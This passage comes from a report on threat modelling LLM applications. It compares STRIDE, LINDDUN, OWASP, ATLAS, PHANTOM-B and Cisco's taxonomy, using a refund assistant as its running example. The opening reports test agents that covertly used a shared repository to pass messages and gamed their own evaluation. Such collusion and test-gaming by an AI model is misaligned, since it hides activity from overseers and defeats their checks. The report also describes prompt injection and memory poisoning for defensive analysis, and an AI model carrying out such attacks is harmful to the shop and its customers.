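STRIDE does well for its age. An analyst who examined the repository as a data store would have asked who could write to it, and found that many agents that were supposed to be isolated could. But the diagram would have shown no flow between agents, because OpenAI had not intended one, and STRIDE-per-element examines the flows drawn in the diagram. To find the missing flow, the analyst would have had to trace a note into the repository and out to another agent. They would also have needed a reason to suspect the agents, which nccdavid's advice to treat a model as a possible threat actor would have given them.

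ATLAS does not fit this incident well because it describes attacks on AI systems, and here the AI systems were the attackers. A team using it to protect the models from hostile input would have found none to block. ATT&CK suits Hugging Face's side of the incident better because it covers stolen credentials and privilege escalation.

Recording attacks as sequences would still have been useful, because the sequence began two months early. According to OpenAI, agents were already leaving notes in the repository in May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to a test and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The repository failed on 4 July under the volume of activity. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks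 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. Anyone who had recorded the events in order might have seen the notes as preparation for something worse, although this is easier to say in hindsight. Even then, staff would have had to decide when to stop the test, because threat taxonomies don't specify that.

The agentic list comes closest. Its entry on rogue agents mentioned collusion seven months before the incident, so a team that used it had reason to ask whether isolated agents could find a way to communicate. The list is less helpful on the cause, because Sotiropoulos attributes rogue behaviour to repeated injections, drift or compromised components, and an impossible task is not clearly any of these. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry covers what an agent does after it diverges, not what caused the divergence.

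The entry on communication between agents would have led to the wrong control, although it looks relevant. It covers agents that are supposed to exchange messages, and it recommends measures such as signing them. OpenAI needed to prevent the messages altogether, and signatures would have made the agents' message board more reliable instead.

MAESTRO's evaluation and observability layer includes a threat closer to the motive, the manipulation of evaluation metrics. Huang means adversaries who rig benchmarks to favour their own agents, but a team working through that layer could also have asked whether an agent might rig its own test.

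### Old problems under new names

A sceptic could object that most agentic entries rename problems that security engineers have known for decades. Identity and privilege abuse is the clearest case. Sotiropoulos calls his example of this entry a "confused deputy", the term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for somebody who lacks it. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* calls the entry the "agentic evolution" of excessive agency. OWASP's scoring system for agentic risks rests on an "Amplification Principle", which suggests that agency often makes an existing weakness worse.

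The objection holds wherever the old remedy works. The shop can give the assistant its own account instead of the supervisor's login, and check each request against the rights of the customer who made it. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* argues that a confused deputy is worse when it is an agent, because agents have more permissions, act faster and are easier to manipulate through ordinary language. These are good reasons to fix the problem sooner, but they don't change how to fix it.

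The objection is only partly right about memory poisoning. Websites have long faced hostile text that one visitor stores and another visitor's browser runs. Programmers solve this by encoding the text so that the browser displays it without running it. Models have no reliable equivalent, so the shop has to control what enters the memory and whose cases can use it.

The objection fails for much of the July incident, because someone has to trick a confused deputy and nobody had tricked these agents. Tighter permissions would certainly have helped, particularly if agents could not have written to the repository. However, teams usually review permissions one agent at a time, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others.

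Programs have long leaked information through shared storage, but in the older cases somebody wrote a program to use that channel. Here the agents found it while trying to get a passing score, so closing it removes one route but not their incentive to look for others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident a failure of alignment (the models pursued something other than what their developers intended) as much as a failure of security. The company therefore plans to change how it trains and tests models and to strengthen isolation.

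The shop could face a small version of this if it told the assistant to close as many cases as possible. The assistant could close cases quickly by refunding every doubtful claim, and each refund might be within its permissions. A daily refund limit would cap the loss, but the assistant would keep paying doubtful claims up to the limit until the shop changed the instruction.

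## Privacy threats and harms without an attacker

The shop could secure the refund assistant against every intruder and still harm its customers, for example by sending their whole purchase history to another company with each email. Wuyts (2020) points out in *Privacy, Glitter and Unicorns* that even a perfectly secured system can violate its users' privacy. She helped develop LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE that researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium first published in 2011.

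### LINDDUN's seven types

LINDDUN is named after seven types of threat. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) defines them roughly as follows.

| Type | Meaning | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data or actions to learn more about a person or group | The model's provider connects a customer's complaints and infers an illness from what she buys |
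| Identifying | Learning who somebody is | A support note gives no name but mentions "the vet on the island", and the island has only one |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim to a person | The logs prove that a customer told the shop about a diagnosis |
| Detecting | Deducing from observation that somebody is involved | A stranger asks about someone else's order, and the wording of the refusal shows that the order exists |
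| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much personal data | The prompt contains a customer's whole record when the claim concerns one order |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information about the use of their data, or too little control over it | Customers do not know that another company's model reads their emails |
| Non-compliance | Departing from laws, standards or good practice | The shop keeps its logs for longer than the law allows |

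LINDDUN's data disclosure is broader than STRIDE's information disclosure, which requires someone with no right to the information to receive it. The shop can cause data disclosure on its own by collecting or sharing more data than it needs.

According to The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, most companies think mainly about data disclosure and non-compliance and are much less aware of other types of privacy threat. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, calls LINDDUN robust and mature but found drawbacks in using it for the impact assessments in European data protection law. It has proposed a variant, LIINE4DU, with different categories that focus on people's rights and freedoms.

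### Following the customer's data

Analysts usually apply LINDDUN to a data-flow diagram, as they do STRIDE. In the LINDDUN PRO variant, they consider which types of threat could arise in each interaction between two elements. Threat trees break each type down into more specific causes.

Many threat types will not apply to a given interaction, and a worked example by NIST shows how to record the reasons. At one step, a technician receives samples taken from people. NIST concludes that linking is the only relevant threat, because the technician is known to work on a particular disease, which could connect the samples with that disease. It dismisses detecting because the samples have to be identifiable at this stage, which makes detection unavoidable. Since that is a reason to accept the threat, a team in the same position would do better to record it as accepted than as absent.

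For the refund assistant, the flow from the orchestrating code to the hosted model deserves the most attention. Liao and colleagues warn that if a company forwards too much personal data to an outside provider, the provider may be able to profile people across requests and use the profiles for advertising or sell them. To decide on a refund, the model needs the order, its date and whether the parcel arrived. The code can leave out the address and the customer's other orders, and use a random case number instead of an account number. It can also check that the order belongs to the sender and pass the model only the result. Customers will still sign their emails, so these measures make it harder to link requests to the same person but don't prevent it.

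An analyst using STRIDE would ask who can read the support notes in the document store. An analyst who also used LINDDUN would ask whether a note about a faulty kettle needs to mention the kettle's owner.

### What generative models add

Liao and colleagues examined how much of this analysis generative AI changes. They reviewed the research literature and applied ordinary LINDDUN to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about topics such as holidays, finding 127 privacy threats. They then added nine AI-specific causes to LINDDUN's threat trees and tried the extended version on an assistant whose agents book travel, order food and write messages. Only nine of the 98 threats they found in the assistant depended on the additions.

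That suggests a team that knows LINDDUN already has most of what it needs. The trial is weaker evidence that the extended version is complete. Liao and colleagues report that this version needed no further causes, but all the participants were directly involved in the study, and an independent team might have noticed other gaps.

The reviewed literature also emphasises problems that matter less to the shop, which trains no models but has an agent that handles customers' data all day. About 45% of the papers concern users who extract information, most often training data, from a system's output. Only 13% concern agents that expose people's data to outside tools, other agents or attackers.

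One of the additions is fabrication, in which a model invents personal data. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely reported case in which ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. The refund assistant might refuse a claim and tell the customer that she has made three fraudulent claims before, although her record contains none. The usual remedy is to let people correct or erase the data a company holds about them. Bellemans and colleagues argue that this fails for invented data because there is no record to correct, and removing one output does not stop the model from producing a similar one.

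The first part of that argument is too strong for an application that keeps logs, because the shop has stored the accusation and can correct or delete that copy. The second part still holds, because the correction would not affect the next reply. As with the return period, it would be better for the code to supply any statement about a customer's history from the stored records.

Bellemans and colleagues complain that researchers have catalogued privacy threats and remedies separately, with little detailed guidance on which remedy suits which threat. They recommend ruling out infeasible remedies before ranking the rest. For example, a team that calls somebody else's model cannot use techniques that protect personal data by changing the model's training.

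### When a log is both a control and a threat

STRIDE and LINDDUN contradict each other about evidence of what people did. STRIDE treats it as a threat when someone can deny an action (repudiation), while LINDDUN treats it as a threat when they can't (non-repudiation).

The refund assistant's logs show why both can be right. Suppose a customer returns unworn running shoes and explains that she has been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. The logs keep her email, the prompt, the model's output and the refund. If she later denies asking for the money, the shop can use the logs to prove that she did, but a member of staff who knows her can also use them to prove that she has the illness. Liao and colleagues found the same threat in their chatbot, whose logs could stop employees from plausibly denying that they had made sensitive requests.

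The shop needs some records to settle disputes and investigate attacks, but keeping everything would expose the customer for years. Wuyts argues that the needs for evidence and privacy don't have to conflict, because they apply to different parts of a system. In an online election, for example, the organisers may need proof that somebody voted, but nobody should be able to prove whom they voted for.

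The shop could similarly separate the payment from the conversation by replacing its single log with two, as follows. The periods are only illustrative.

| | Payment record | Message log |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Order, amount, date, result of the sender check, the rule that allowed the refund, and a fingerprint of the email | Emails, prompts, model outputs and replies |
| Who can read it | Payments staff and auditors | Investigators, who must record a reason |
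| How long the shop keeps it | Six years | 60 days, or until an open dispute or investigation ends |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the email's text and a secret key. If the customer later produces a copy of her email, the shop can check it against the fingerprint without having kept the text. Without the key, anyone with the payment record could guess at the wording and test each guess. The rule should be a fixed label such as "unworn, within 30 days", since a free-text reason would bring the diagnosis back into the long-lived record.

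After 60 days, the shop can still show that it refunded the shoes at the request of someone who passed the sender check, but not what she said about her health. Until then, her health information is still exposed, but to fewer people.

Under this design, if an attack comes to light after three months, investigators will have the payments but not the emails behind them. They could still spot a series of claims for £29, but they could not learn which hidden instruction had worked. If the shop gave the assistant memory, it would need to keep each email for at least as long as it used the summary of that case, so that it could trace a poisoned summary to its source. Deleting the message log does little to protect privacy if the provider keeps the same prompts for a year.

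The division also has to depend on whose actions the logs record. An employee who edits the refund policy has a much weaker claim to deniability than a customer who mentions an illness, so the shop can keep a firm, long-lived record of who changed which document.

### False output, bias and over-reliance

Some harms can occur without an intruder or a company that collects too much data. NIST's AI 600-1, a 2024 companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, lists 12 risks that are specific to generative AI or made worse by it, and suggests actions to manage them. The MIT AI Risk Repository, also from 2024, is a database of risks drawn from many earlier frameworks. It sorts them into seven domains and also by cause: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

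Both cover three kinds of failure that an analyst looking for attackers could easily miss.

| Failure | In the refund assistant | Risk in NIST AI 600-1 | Domain in the MIT repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| False output | The kettle reply | Confabulation | Misinformation |
| Bias | The assistant refuses more valid claims when customers write poor English | Harmful bias and homogenization | Discrimination and toxicity |
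| Over-reliance | A supervisor approves whatever refund the model's summary recommends | Human-AI configuration | Human-computer interaction |

OWASP's list includes false output under misinformation, which ranked high in its incident record, and PHANTOM-B has entries for bias and over-reliance.

Teams need different evidence for each of these failures. To find false output, the shop can compare a sample of replies with the policy, and one reply that contradicts it is enough to show an error.

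One reply can't show bias, because a single refusal may look reasonable. The shop could write 200 claims, each in fluent and in poor English, and send both versions to a test copy of the assistant. The assistant might approve 180 of the fluent versions (90%) but only 156 of the others (78%), even though both versions of each claim state the same facts. Because the claims are made up, the shop also doesn't need to collect data about its customers' backgrounds, which would create another privacy threat.

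Testing the model will not reveal over-reliance, because over-reliance is how people behave when they use it. The shop could add some deliberately wrong summaries to a supervisor's queue, with the payments disabled, and count how many the supervisor rejects.

Liao and colleagues bring some of these failures into privacy analysis. They found many threats that arise because users don't understand how AI systems work, and they added interference with personal decisions to LINDDUN. In one of their examples, a chatbot tells an employee that it has approved a holiday and later denies having said so. They treat this as manipulation, but a model without access to the earlier conversation could produce the same contradiction. The remedy would then be to look up holidays in the company's records rather than to study the chatbot's influence on the employee.

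### Whether these harms belong in a security threat model

Security specialists could reasonably leave failures without an attacker to somebody else. Chang and colleagues argue for a single taxonomy of attacks and harmful content because attackers exploit both kinds of weakness and often combine them. In their example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past content filters and steal training data at the same time. A broader argument for including failures without an attacker is that accidents and attacks often involve the same components, which the same people maintain and the same controls protect.

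The case for treating harms without an attacker separately is that they need different expertise. A penetration tester may know nothing about measuring discrimination, and a list that includes every possible harm may leave a team too little time for the attacks. Time is a serious worry because these lists can be long. The privacy analysis of one chatbot produced 127 threats, and Liao and colleagues describe another resource, PLOT4AI, with 138 cards on topics that extend to environmental impact. Chang and colleagues define AI safety to include behaving "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values", which no team could finish checking.

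Their example is also weaker than it looks, because it involves an attacker. It shows that one attack can cause several kinds of harm, but not that a security team should study harms that nobody intends. Even they put attack techniques and their 25 categories of harmful content in separate components of their taxonomy.

Suppose a customer asks to return a kettle after 45 days, and the model misreads the 30-day return limit as 60 days and requests a £40 refund. Another customer gets the same refund by sending an email with a hidden false statement that the limit is now 60 days. The MIT repository would classify the cause of the first as an unintentional failure of the AI system and the cause of the second as an intentional human act. But both payments go through the same refund tool, which one developer maintains, and checking the purchase date against a protected copy of the rules would stop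 both.

The accident can also turn into an attack if customers learn which question makes the assistant accept late returns.

However, the two cases need separate estimates of risk. If a review of 1,000 ordinary refunds finds 20 mistakes, the shop can expect an error rate of about 2%, which costs £800 for every 1,000 refunds of £40 each. That rate is almost no use for estimating losses from the attack, because someone who finds a wording that works can send it from 500 accounts and collect £20,000. To estimate this risk, the shop needs testers who keep changing their emails until one succeeds.

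The argument for separation is stronger when the assistant wrongly refuses a refund. No request reaches the refund tool, so a check there cannot help. An employee could cause refusals by planting a false rule in the document store. Restricting who can edit the policy would make that harder, but it would not change the assistant's tendency to refuse customers who write poor English. Letting customers appeal to a person would help in both cases, but the customer support manager would probably run the appeals, and finding the bias would require somebody who understands statistics.

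A security team should therefore include accidents that end in an action it can check, such as a payment. It should also record the possibility of biased refusals, because it is already examining the assistant and may be the first to notice them. But it should ask someone who can run the comparison of 200 claims to test for bias, since the team couldn't detect it from polite and plausible refusals to a few test emails.

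## Procedures that combine several frameworks

No framework described so far covers everything that could go wrong with the refund assistant. The shop could apply several in sequence to the same diagram, or use STRIDE on the whole system and a short LLM-specific list on the parts around the model. Alternatively, it could adopt a single taxonomy whose creators say it covers what the others leave out.

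### Several frameworks in sequence

Two researchers have written three papers about one healthcare assistant, which uses medical records to answer questions from patients and doctors. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, adapted its design from openCHA, an open-source health agent. An orchestrator plans each task, fetches records, consults outside services such as a translator and a medical knowledge base, and prompts an LLM. Over the three papers, the researchers took these steps:

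1. They drew a data-flow diagram with five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and 33 flows, and marked eight trust boundaries on it.
2. They applied STRIDE-per-element. To make its categories more specific, they filled them with attacks from ATLAS, ordinary attacks such as intercepting traffic, and two entries from OWASP's LLM list that had no equivalent in ATLAS (insecure output handling and excessive agency).
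3. They sorted the threats into three types. Conventional threats target the infrastructure, adversarial threats target the model itself (for example, by copying it), and conversational threats such as prompt injection work through the text that the model reads.
4. They matched the threats to the boundaries, treating every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path.
5. They built attack trees for three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and making the records unavailable. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into steps, some of which are alternatives while others are all necessary.
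6. They scored the paths through the trees and compared defences.

With this sequence, a team learns where each threat occurs as well as its name. Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection both in the flow from the user to the web application and in the LLM process. Security engineers can filter the flow, but only data scientists can train the model to reject hostile input. A team with only OWASP's entry would know about prompt injection but might not notice that both groups need to act on it.

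The trees also show where attacks share a cause. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, indirect prompt injection and knowledge base poisoning both depend on the system using outside text without cleaning it, so one improvement would hinder both. The paper derives four risks from the tree for interfering with medical procedures and scores each one by multiplying likelihood by impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

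| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised medical procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The likelihood of each outcome generally comes from the easiest path to it. For misdiagnosis, that path is direct prompt injection, which requires no medical knowledge or special access.

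### Scoring the paths

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, replaced these judgements with scores from CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. For each step in a tree, they looked for a similar publicly recorded flaw and used its exploitability rating. That rating is higher if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no privileges, faces few complications and doesn't depend on anyone else's action.

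They treated a typical attack as two stages: gaining access and then carrying out the attack. If there are several ways to gain access, the easiest one sets the rating for that stage. Because the attacker needs both stages, the harder one sets the rating for the path:

path exploitability = min(access, execution)

Adding a fixed amount for impact gives the final score. Before any defences, 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees scored 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their assumptions, since most branches involve an attacker with easy network access and each goal has a high impact of only one kind. The scores therefore barely help in deciding which branch to deal with first. They are more informative about defences, as in these results for prompt injection.

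| Defences | Access | Execution | Path | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| A control on the easiest way in | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Controls on all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Controls on all five ways in, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Human approval is in the most expensive class of control, yet it doesn't lower the score once the hospital has made access difficult. It would lower the score for the refund assistant. Anyone can email the shop, so the access stage stays at 3.89 and only the execution stage can improve. Guardrails would lower the path's score to 2.22, and adding human approval would lower it to 1.62.

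Nagaraja and Bahsi hold impact constant when they compare defences, so capping the size of the shop's refunds would not change the score, although it might be the cheapest way to limit losses.

### Whether flows inside a boundary are safe

Nagaraja and Bahsi have a reasonable case for assuming that flows within a trust boundary are secure. An outside attacker has to cross a boundary somewhere, so a team that examines every crossing should have a chance to stop the attack there and can skip the remaining flows.

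The orchestrator's boundary contains a task executor, a task planner and a data store that both use. Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the external knowledge base telling the assistant to disregard penicillin allergies. An analyst would examine the flow that brings this instruction across the boundary when the executor fetches it. But if the filter at the boundary misses the instruction, the executor saves it in the shared store and the planner later copies it into a prompt. The analyst would skip these last two flows because they are inside the boundary.

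The researchers' later work counts against the assumption. Their attack trees include "unvalidated shared context memory" as a weakness and memory poisoning as an attack, both inside the orchestrator. The researchers recommend checking the integrity of information passed between the orchestrator's stages and restricting who can write to the memory. An integrity check would reveal changes to the sentence about allergies after the executor saved it, but not that the sentence was malicious when it arrived.

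The risk of one patient's data affecting another's care is an even clearer counterexample, because it doesn't require hostile text. Both patients' data can enter legitimately and then mix in the orchestrator's memory, so even a perfect filter at the boundary would have nothing to block.

The assumption did less harm than it might have, because STRIDE-per-element also examines the elements themselves. In their first paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi analysed the orchestrator's data store and found that an attacker could tamper with its contents. A team could keep most of the saving by skipping an internal flow only if it carries no text from outsiders and doesn't mix different people's data. Under that rule, the shop would examine the flow that carries saved case summaries into later prompts, even if it drew the code and the summaries inside one boundary.

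### The cost of working in sequence

The main objection to this procedure is the amount of work. By the count used earlier for the refund assistant, the healthcare diagram gives 164 combinations of element and STRIDE category, before anyone consults ATLAS or draws an attack tree. The first paper has room to analyse only four of the 49 elements. A full analysis may be worthwhile for a system that can injure patients, but few teams would do one for a chatbot that recommends household products.

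It is also hard to tell how much each framework contributed. The papers use the catalogues to fill STRIDE's categories, so they don't show which threats would have been found using STRIDE alone. When the second paper was written, experts had not yet validated the risk assessment.

A longer sequence does not fix a narrow scope either. Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy, so they left out OWASP's entry on over-reliance. The assistant could recommend a dangerous dose without any attacker, and their procedure would not cover that risk, although the omitted entry was related to it.

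### A short list for the LLM parts

Shostack divides the work by component instead. A team diagrams the system, applies STRIDE or a similar method to all of it, and then uses PHANTOM-B on the parts that involve an LLM. In the refund assistant, those are the hosted model and the orchestrating code that prepares its input and acts on its output. PHANTOM-B, which he published in July 2026, is an acronym for eight prompts.

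| Prompt | Concern | Question about the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model treats input as instructions | What could a customer's email make the assistant do? |
| Hallucination | Output conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense | What happens if a reply gives the wrong return period? |
| Anthropomorphization | People expect the model to behave like a person | Do the developers expect it to obey "never refund without evidence" as an employee would? |
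| Non-explainability | Nobody can say why the model produced an output | Could the shop justify a refusal to the customer? |
| Training issues | The training data is poor or poisoned | What does the shop know about the model it chose? |
| Over-reliance | People or programs accept output without enough oversight | Who would notice a bad refund? |
| Missing security engineering | The team has skipped ordinary security work | Has anyone analysed the refund tool with STRIDE? |
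| Biases | Output reflects unfair or unrepresentative patterns | Does the assistant refuse more claims in poor English? |

Shostack intends these as prompts for finding specific threats, not as categories for sorting them. This avoids the problem with the malicious email, which fitted several STRIDE categories. It doesn't matter whether the team thinks of a bad refund under hallucination or over-reliance, as long as someone writes it down.

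If the shop asks the model why it refused a claim, the model will produce a plausible answer rather than an accurate account of how it reached the decision. To explain the refusal, the shop would need a record of the evidence and the rule that its code applied. Shostack also cites research in which attackers needed only about 250 documents to poison the training of models of very different sizes. The shop can't change the training data, but it can consider this risk when it chooses a model.

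### The argument for a short list

Shostack and his colleagues defend this division of labour in the white paper and several blog posts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A team should apply STRIDE or something similar to the whole system anyway.
2. The larger AI catalogues repeat much of what this finds.
3. Teams have little time, and lose interest when a list keeps leading them to threats they already know.
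4. The second list should therefore be short and contain only what the first method is likely to miss.
5. PHANTOM-B is such a list.

The first premise is sound, since most of an LLM application is ordinary software. Dandy's *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* supports the second and third with experience from client work. She reports, believably, that engineers lose interest in a catalogue after an afternoon of finding what they already knew. But Dandy works for Shostack's company, gives no figures, and ends by promoting his book. Companies that hire consultants to help with threat modelling may also struggle with it more than most.

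The step to the fourth premise is weaker, because two entries can name the same threat without giving the same information. For example, ATLAS's entries often give testers details that STRIDE's categories lack. A list of only new threats would lose some of these details, though its users could still look them up in ATLAS later for the few threats that seem most serious.

PHANTOM-B doesn't quite satisfy its own requirement either. Shostack calls missing security engineering a "catch all", and STRIDE should find most of what it covers. It is a sensible reminder for teams that have skipped STRIDE, but it adds little for those that have followed his procedure. None of the eight prompts explicitly covers communication between agents, so a team with a warehouse agent would need another source for that threat.

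The white paper compares PHANTOM-B with other tools. In the table below, "new threats" means what Shostack calls "threat uniqueness". BIML is the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, SAIF is Google's Secure AI Framework, and the AI Exchange is another OWASP guide.

| Tool | Best suited to | Effort to learn | Effort to use | New threats | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | LLM users | Low | Low | High | Low |
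| ATLAS | LLM users | High | High | Medium | High |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs | Developers | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| SAIF | LLM engineers | Medium | Low | High | High |
| AI Exchange | Data scientists | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| BIML's risk analysis | LLM trainers | High | High | High | High |
| MAESTRO | Not evaluated | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

The ratings are Shostack's own judgements, and he sells training in this field. The gap on new threats between "high" for PHANTOM-B and "low" for OWASP is hard to justify, because both lists include prompt injection, poisoned training data and false output. Even if the ratings are right, the table doesn't clearly favour PHANTOM-B. SAIF matches it on ease of use and new threats and has more detail, but takes more effort to learn.

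Shostack + Associates' *A busy Black Hat* calls PHANTOM-B "practical and validated", but the white paper describes no trial and advises readers to try the tool for themselves. The shop could do so with little effort. PHANTOM-B's eight short prompts would lead it to the malicious email, the kettle reply and the biased refusals, which is a good result for such a short list. They would be much less help in working out how an attack like EchoLeak gets data past several filters, a limitation Shostack acknowledges by rating PHANTOM-B "low" for detail.

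He also deliberately leaves out threats to those who train LLMs. The entry on training issues helps a team choose a model, but it doesn't cover how to protect training data.

### One taxonomy in place of several

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework (Chang and colleagues, December 2025) uses a single taxonomy to cover attacks, harmful content and the supply chain, instead of combining several. It has 19 objectives (what an attacker wants), 40 techniques and 112 more specific subtechniques. A fourth level, procedures, would contain the exact tools and steps, but Cisco doesn't catalogue these because they change too quickly.

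Three failures of the refund assistant would fit as follows.

| Failure | Objective | Technique | Subtechnique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The malicious email | Goal hijacking | Indirect prompt injection | Obfuscation |
| A reply with another customer's address | Data privacy violations | Data exfiltration or exposure | LLM data leakage |
| The kettle reply | Harmful, misleading or inaccurate content | Harmful content | Hallucinations or misinformation |

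Two more lists link back to these entries. One has 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and the other has 22 supply-chain threats, such as malicious code hidden in a model's files.

A team starts with the objectives that matter most to its business, finds the techniques that serve them, and tests the system against those its existing controls handle worst. Chang and colleagues recommend combining attack techniques with types of harmful content, for instance by testing whether each way of getting round a model's safety training can produce each type. Combining Cisco's three kinds of indirect injection with all 25 content categories would give the shop 75 combinations. It could drop most, including those on animal abuse, but should keep the ones on harassment, since hidden text might make the assistant insult a customer.

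The best reason to adopt the framework is that people with different jobs could use the same names. If hidden text produces an abusive reply, a security tester and a content moderator could record the attack and the abuse in one scheme. This would be valuable in a large company that tests many models, especially if some process images or sound.

However, the framework's numbering joins security and safety more closely than its definitions do. All 25 content categories are subtechniques of a single objective, although Chang and colleagues define objectives as attackers' goals. Nobody had such a goal when the assistant gave an honest customer the wrong return period for the kettle. Chang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the report that harmful output need not result from an attack, and the framework has a category for the kettle reply, but that category sits in a hierarchy designed around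 attackers' goals.

The safety part also has surprising gaps. None of the 25 categories covers unequal treatment, even though Chang and colleagues include fairness in their definition of AI safety. Hate speech is probably the closest, but it doesn't include a polite refusal to a customer who writes poor English. Over-reliance has no category either. PHANTOM-B's eight prompts cover both problems, but none of Cisco's 112 subtechniques covers either.

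### Whether Cisco's framework replaces the others

Cisco's framework could replace some lists of attacks, but not the methods for examining a system. It gives no procedure for going through a diagram part by part, so the shop would still need something like STRIDE-per-element to find that the refund tool's confirmation contains an address. It also has no entry for a customer who falsely denies requesting a refund.

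The shop would still want the mitigations in OWASP's list and ATLAS, because Chang and colleagues say their first release doesn't comprehensively map objectives to controls.

The new names also create work, because someone has to translate any problem that an outside tester reports under OWASP's or ATLAS's name. The report uses the identifier AITech-1.3 for multi-agent prompt injection in an example in the main text but for goal manipulation in the appendix, so a team should record each entry's name as well as its number.

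For a small team like the shop's, the framework is one more list, but it is useful as a final check on a set of tests because the team can skim 40 techniques quickly and may notice one it forgot.

### Choosing a procedure

The choice depends partly on who runs the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi ran a downloaded model on their own infrastructure, so they drew it as a process. They note that if they had used a provider's API, they would have drawn the model as an external entity, as in the refund assistant's diagram, and had to consider stolen API keys. PHANTOM-B suits both arrangements because Shostack wrote it for anyone who calls an LLM, including one on their own hardware. Teams that train models also need a source that covers training.

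Time matters just as much. A team with one afternoon will probably learn more by finishing a short analysis than by completing the first tenth of a long one. A team with several weeks has time to build attack trees, but should reserve them for the outcomes that would do the most damage.

| Team's position | One afternoon | Several weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a provider's model | By component: STRIDE on the whole system, then PHANTOM-B on the LLM parts | The same, followed by ATLAS and attack trees for the two or three worst outcomes |
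| Hosts a downloaded model | By component, with the model drawn as a process and a check on where its files came from | In sequence, with Cisco's supply-chain list for the model's files |
| Trains or fine-tunes a model | By component for the application, plus STRIDE on the sources of training data | In sequence, with NIST's attack taxonomy for the training stages, and Cisco's taxonomy if several teams need common names for their tests |

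## Matching the entries of one framework to another's

Suppose the shop hires a tester who reports the malicious email under its ATLAS name, while the shop files its own findings under OWASP names. Someone has to work out which OWASP entry the report belongs to. A crosswalk can help, because it lists which entries of one taxonomy correspond to which entries of another. But many crosswalks only put two entries side by side, so the reader has to guess what kind of correspondence the compiler meant.

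### Five kinds of correspondence

A crosswalk is a relation between the entries of two taxonomies. A complete one consists of triples (a, r, b), where a is an entry in the first taxonomy, b is an entry in the second, and r is how they correspond. Five values of r are common.

| a is ... b | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the same as | Every case of a is a case of b, and the reverse | Indirect prompt injection in ATLAS and in NIST's attack taxonomy |
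| broader than | Every case of b is a case of a, but not the reverse | STRIDE's information disclosure and OWASP's system prompt leakage |
| narrower than | Every case of a is a case of b, but not the reverse | Prompt injection in ATLAS and in OWASP's list |
| a cause of | A case of a can bring about a case of b | OWASP's prompt injection and its sensitive information disclosure |
| merely related to | None of the above, but the two share a subject | OWASP's misinformation and PHANTOM-B's over-reliance |

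One counterexample can settle most of these tests. If an honest customer pastes in "we have approved your refund", that is prompt injection under OWASP but not under ATLAS, which describes what attackers do. So the two entries are not the same, despite their names. Even the pair in the first row may differ in borderline cases. For example, a false refund policy contains no command, so analysts could disagree about whether it is an injection.

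The type of relation determines what the shop can do with the tester's report. If two entries are the same, the shop can swap one label for the other. If the ATLAS entry is narrower, the shop can relabel the report with the OWASP name, but it can't assume that everything under that name fits the ATLAS entry. If one entry causes the other, the shop needs both, because they describe different stages of the same incident. If the entries are merely related, the shop has a reason to read the other entry but can't substitute it.

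### ThreMoLIA's seven techniques

Jedrzejewski and colleagues planned ThreMoLIA, a tool that would use an LLM to write threat models of LLM applications. Their plan includes a small table linking seven ATLAS techniques to four entries in OWASP's 2023 list. Three cells in the OWASP column are blank, most likely because the entry above also applies to them. The links below assume this.

| ATLAS techniques | OWASP entry in 2023 |
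|---|---|
| Prompt injection, prompt self-replication, jailbreak | Prompt injection |
| Meta prompt extraction, discovering hallucinations | Insecure output handling |
| Plugin compromise | Insecure plugin design |
| Data leakage | Sensitive information disclosure |

The crosswalk doesn't specify how the entries in each row are related, and no single relation would fit every row. Jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safety training, is arguably narrower than OWASP's prompt injection. Plugin compromise is an attack, while insecure plugin design is the flaw that makes the attack possible. Data leakage and sensitive information disclosure are nearly the same.

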